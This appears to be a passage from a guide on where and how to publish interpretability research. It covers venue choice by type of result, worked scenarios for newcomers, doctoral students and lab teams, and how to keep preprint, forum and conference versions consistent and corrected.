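These cases are all successes, so they aren't a fair sample. LessWrong counts the grokking post among its best of 2022. Nanda co-wrote both that work and the refusal paper, and by 2024 he was well known. All three conference papers were accepted within about five months of becoming public, whereas the main tracks reject roughly three quarters of submissions. An ordinary paper may need two or three attempts, or remain a preprint. A better study would take every interpretability post from one month, including those that got no replies, and follow them for two years.

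### Choosing a route

The kind of result suggests a starting point:

| Result | First version | Worth adding later |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit in an open model | Forum post or preprint, with code | Workshop paper, or main track if it teaches something about other models |
| New method | Preprint with code | Main-track paper and a practical post |
| Negative result | Forum post | Workshop paper, or TMLR if the tests are thorough |
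| Replication | Forum post or preprint | TMLR |
| Preliminary observation | Forum post or short lab note | Nothing until there is better evidence |
| Finding on a private model | Lab website, with tests on an open model | Preprint |

After that, the author can work through four more considerations in this order.

1. How strong is the evidence? If one more week of tests could overturn the main claim, run them or publish a post that says so. A preprint is permanent, so it should wait until the author would defend its main claim to a hostile expert.
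2. Who needs to read it? For AI safety researchers, write a forum post. For linguists, choose arXiv's cs.CL category and consider BlackboxNLP. People who build models are more likely to come across the work at a general machine learning conference or on social media.
3. Who will judge the author? Someone applying for a doctorate or a visa gets more from an accepted paper than someone whose next employer already reads the forums. An author who has several accepted papers may gain little from another.
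4. How much time is there? A careful post may take a few days once the experiments are finished, and turning it into a preprint takes a few more. A conference paper needs at least another week or two, then months of waiting. If a job application is due before the decision, a workshop may be more useful.

These considerations sometimes conflict. For example, a student may need a main-track conference paper but have only a suggestive result from one model. The venue should still fit the evidence, because submitting a weak claim to a better venue doesn't make it stronger. The student can publish the observation as a post and use a different project for the conference. But if the evidence is good enough for several venues, career needs are a legitimate reason to choose a more formal one.

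#### A newcomer with a negative result

Suppose a newcomer tries to make an open model more polite by steering it with sparse autoencoder features, and finds that this works no better than asking for politeness in the prompt. Nanda would consider a well-tested result like this valuable. But he warns that a method can fail because the researcher is inexperienced or unlucky, and a newcomer has no track record to help readers judge whether that happened.

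The newcomer can reduce this doubt by using the same code to reproduce a published case where steering works. If that fails too, the problem is probably in the code. If it succeeds, the negative result becomes much more convincing. Trying several steering strengths is also important, since one bad setting could explain the failure. A random direction is another useful comparison. Nanda cites a method for removing knowledge from models. Its inventors credited a meaningful direction, but others later found that a random one worked just as well. That finding is still a criticism of a method, but it shows readers why the original result was misleading.

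Next, the newcomer should publish a forum post with the code, the successful reproduction and a few randomly chosen outputs. It's worth emailing the first author of the paper that inspired the project with a specific question, because first authors tend to have more time than famous senior authors. If the result holds up after readers comment, the newcomer can turn it into a four-page workshop paper. It then also makes sense to post a version on arXiv, if somebody will endorse the submission.

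Aiming for the main track would be a mistake without an explanation of the failure or tests on several models and tasks. The post may also help the newcomer's career even if it gets few votes, since Nanda says he often thinks well of people who publish careful negative results.

#### A doctoral student with a new method

A doctoral student who has invented a better way to find circuits has good reason to aim for a main-track paper. The thesis committee and future employers will recognise it, and reviewers know how to assess new methods.

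The student should compare the method with the strongest existing one and spend as long tuning the competitor as the new method. If the method has three new parts, the student should test it with each part removed to see which ones are useful. The student should also include a task where the answer is already known, since a method can produce an attractive circuit that is wrong.

The time left before a deadline may limit which conference is realistic. A student who starts planning in early December 2026 has about seven weeks until ICML's deadline on 22 January. Following Nanda's advice to reserve a month for writing leaves less than three weeks for experiments, which is enough to finish a missing comparison but not to test the method properly for the first time. If the main experiments are still unfinished, waiting for the NeurIPS deadline in the spring is better than sending ICML a paper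 that relies on promised results.

Cunningham and colleagues' schedule is worth copying where each venue's rules allow it: a preprint around the time of submission, a short forum summary, and a non-archival workshop during the review period. The forum version can explain how to choose settings and what to do when the method fails. If another group seems close to the same idea, the preprint should come first, even if that means submitting to the conference a few months later.

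#### A laboratory team with a finding on a private model

A team at an AI company may find a circuit in a model that nobody outside the company can inspect. Conference reviewers would have to take much of the evidence on trust. Anonymous review is also difficult, because a paper about a private model's internals more or less reveals where its authors work.

The team's own website is a sensible first venue, once the company has decided the finding is safe to release. Before publishing, the team should try to reproduce the effect on an open model and release the code. If the reproduction fails, the team should report the failure in the article. It also helps to send drafts to outsiders who are likely to disagree, and to publish their comments unedited.

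Adding a preprint takes little extra work. Peer review is optional for the laboratory but matters more to its junior members, who may later apply for jobs elsewhere. If they need an accepted paper, they could base it on the open-model experiments, which reviewers could check.

### Keeping the versions consistent

A result published in several versions needs some maintenance, because readers usually find one version through a search or a link and may not know the others exist.

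Publishing the same work in several places can confuse readers, as happened with Cunningham and colleagues' paper. Its title is given as "Interpretable Directions" in the forum summary and "Interpretable Features" on arXiv. Cunningham is the first author on arXiv, but the conference proceedings list the work as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), and one author appears under two surnames. A reader who sees both "Cunningham et al., 2023" and "Huben et al., 2024" in a bibliography could easily take them for independent findings.

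The best version to cite is the one that contains the claim. For the algorithm behind grokking, that is the conference paper, which Barez and colleagues cite in their 2026 survey. For Nanda's broader speculation about phase changes, the forum post is the better source. When the versions agree, the proceedings are usually the safest choice because they won't change. If the argument depends on a detail that differs between preprint versions, the citation should include the version number. A claim about who was first needs a citation to the earliest public version, even if it was a rough post.

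The abstract alone may not show which version is best. The grokking paper's arXiv abstract divides training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, while the one in its OpenReview record doesn't mention these phases. The sparse autoencoder paper's arXiv and ICLR abstracts are identical, but its last arXiv revision was on 4 October 2023, six months before ICLR's deadline for final versions, so the preprint lacks any changes the authors made in response to reviewers.

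Links between versions take only a few minutes to add. A notice at the top of the grokking post links to the "significantly updated" paper, and Arditi and colleagues added a link to their forum post the day after the preprint appeared. Links from the arXiv page are easier to forget. The pages for the refusal and sparse autoencoder papers don't mention that conferences accepted them. Authors can add this in arXiv's comments field, along with links to the code and the forum discussion. They should also use the same title and author order everywhere, or explain any change.

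If the authors took Nanda's advice and undid some of the changes they had made for reviewers, the preprint will differ from the proceedings version. They should explain the differences in a short note in the preprint. Otherwise readers may assume the arXiv text is out of date.

Corrections are harder because some copies are difficult to change. A practical order is to correct the preprint first, then add a dated note at the top of the forum post and update the code's instructions. If the conference won't replace its copy, notes in the preprint and the post can at least warn readers that it contains the error. Small errors deserve attention too, since one wrong word can reverse a sentence's meaning. For example, a reader of the grokking post noticed that it described the loss on unseen sums as "low" instead of "high".

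One commenter on that post set a good example of how to correct a mistake. They had argued that grokking depends on a particular training algorithm, then realised in January 2023 that the argument relied on a false assumption. They added a dated explanation above the original comment and left the old text in place, so later readers could follow both the mistake and the replies to it.

Authors sometimes acknowledge a mistake where few readers of the original will see it. In his advice on writing papers, Nanda wrote that later work had found a different explanation for the group-composition networks he studied with Chughtai and Chan. He had felt very confident because he predicted the matrix algorithm before the main evidence came in. His account is frank and useful, but readers of the 2023 conference paper have no reason to look for it in a guide to academic writing. A sentence and a link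 on the paper's arXiv page would reach far more of them.
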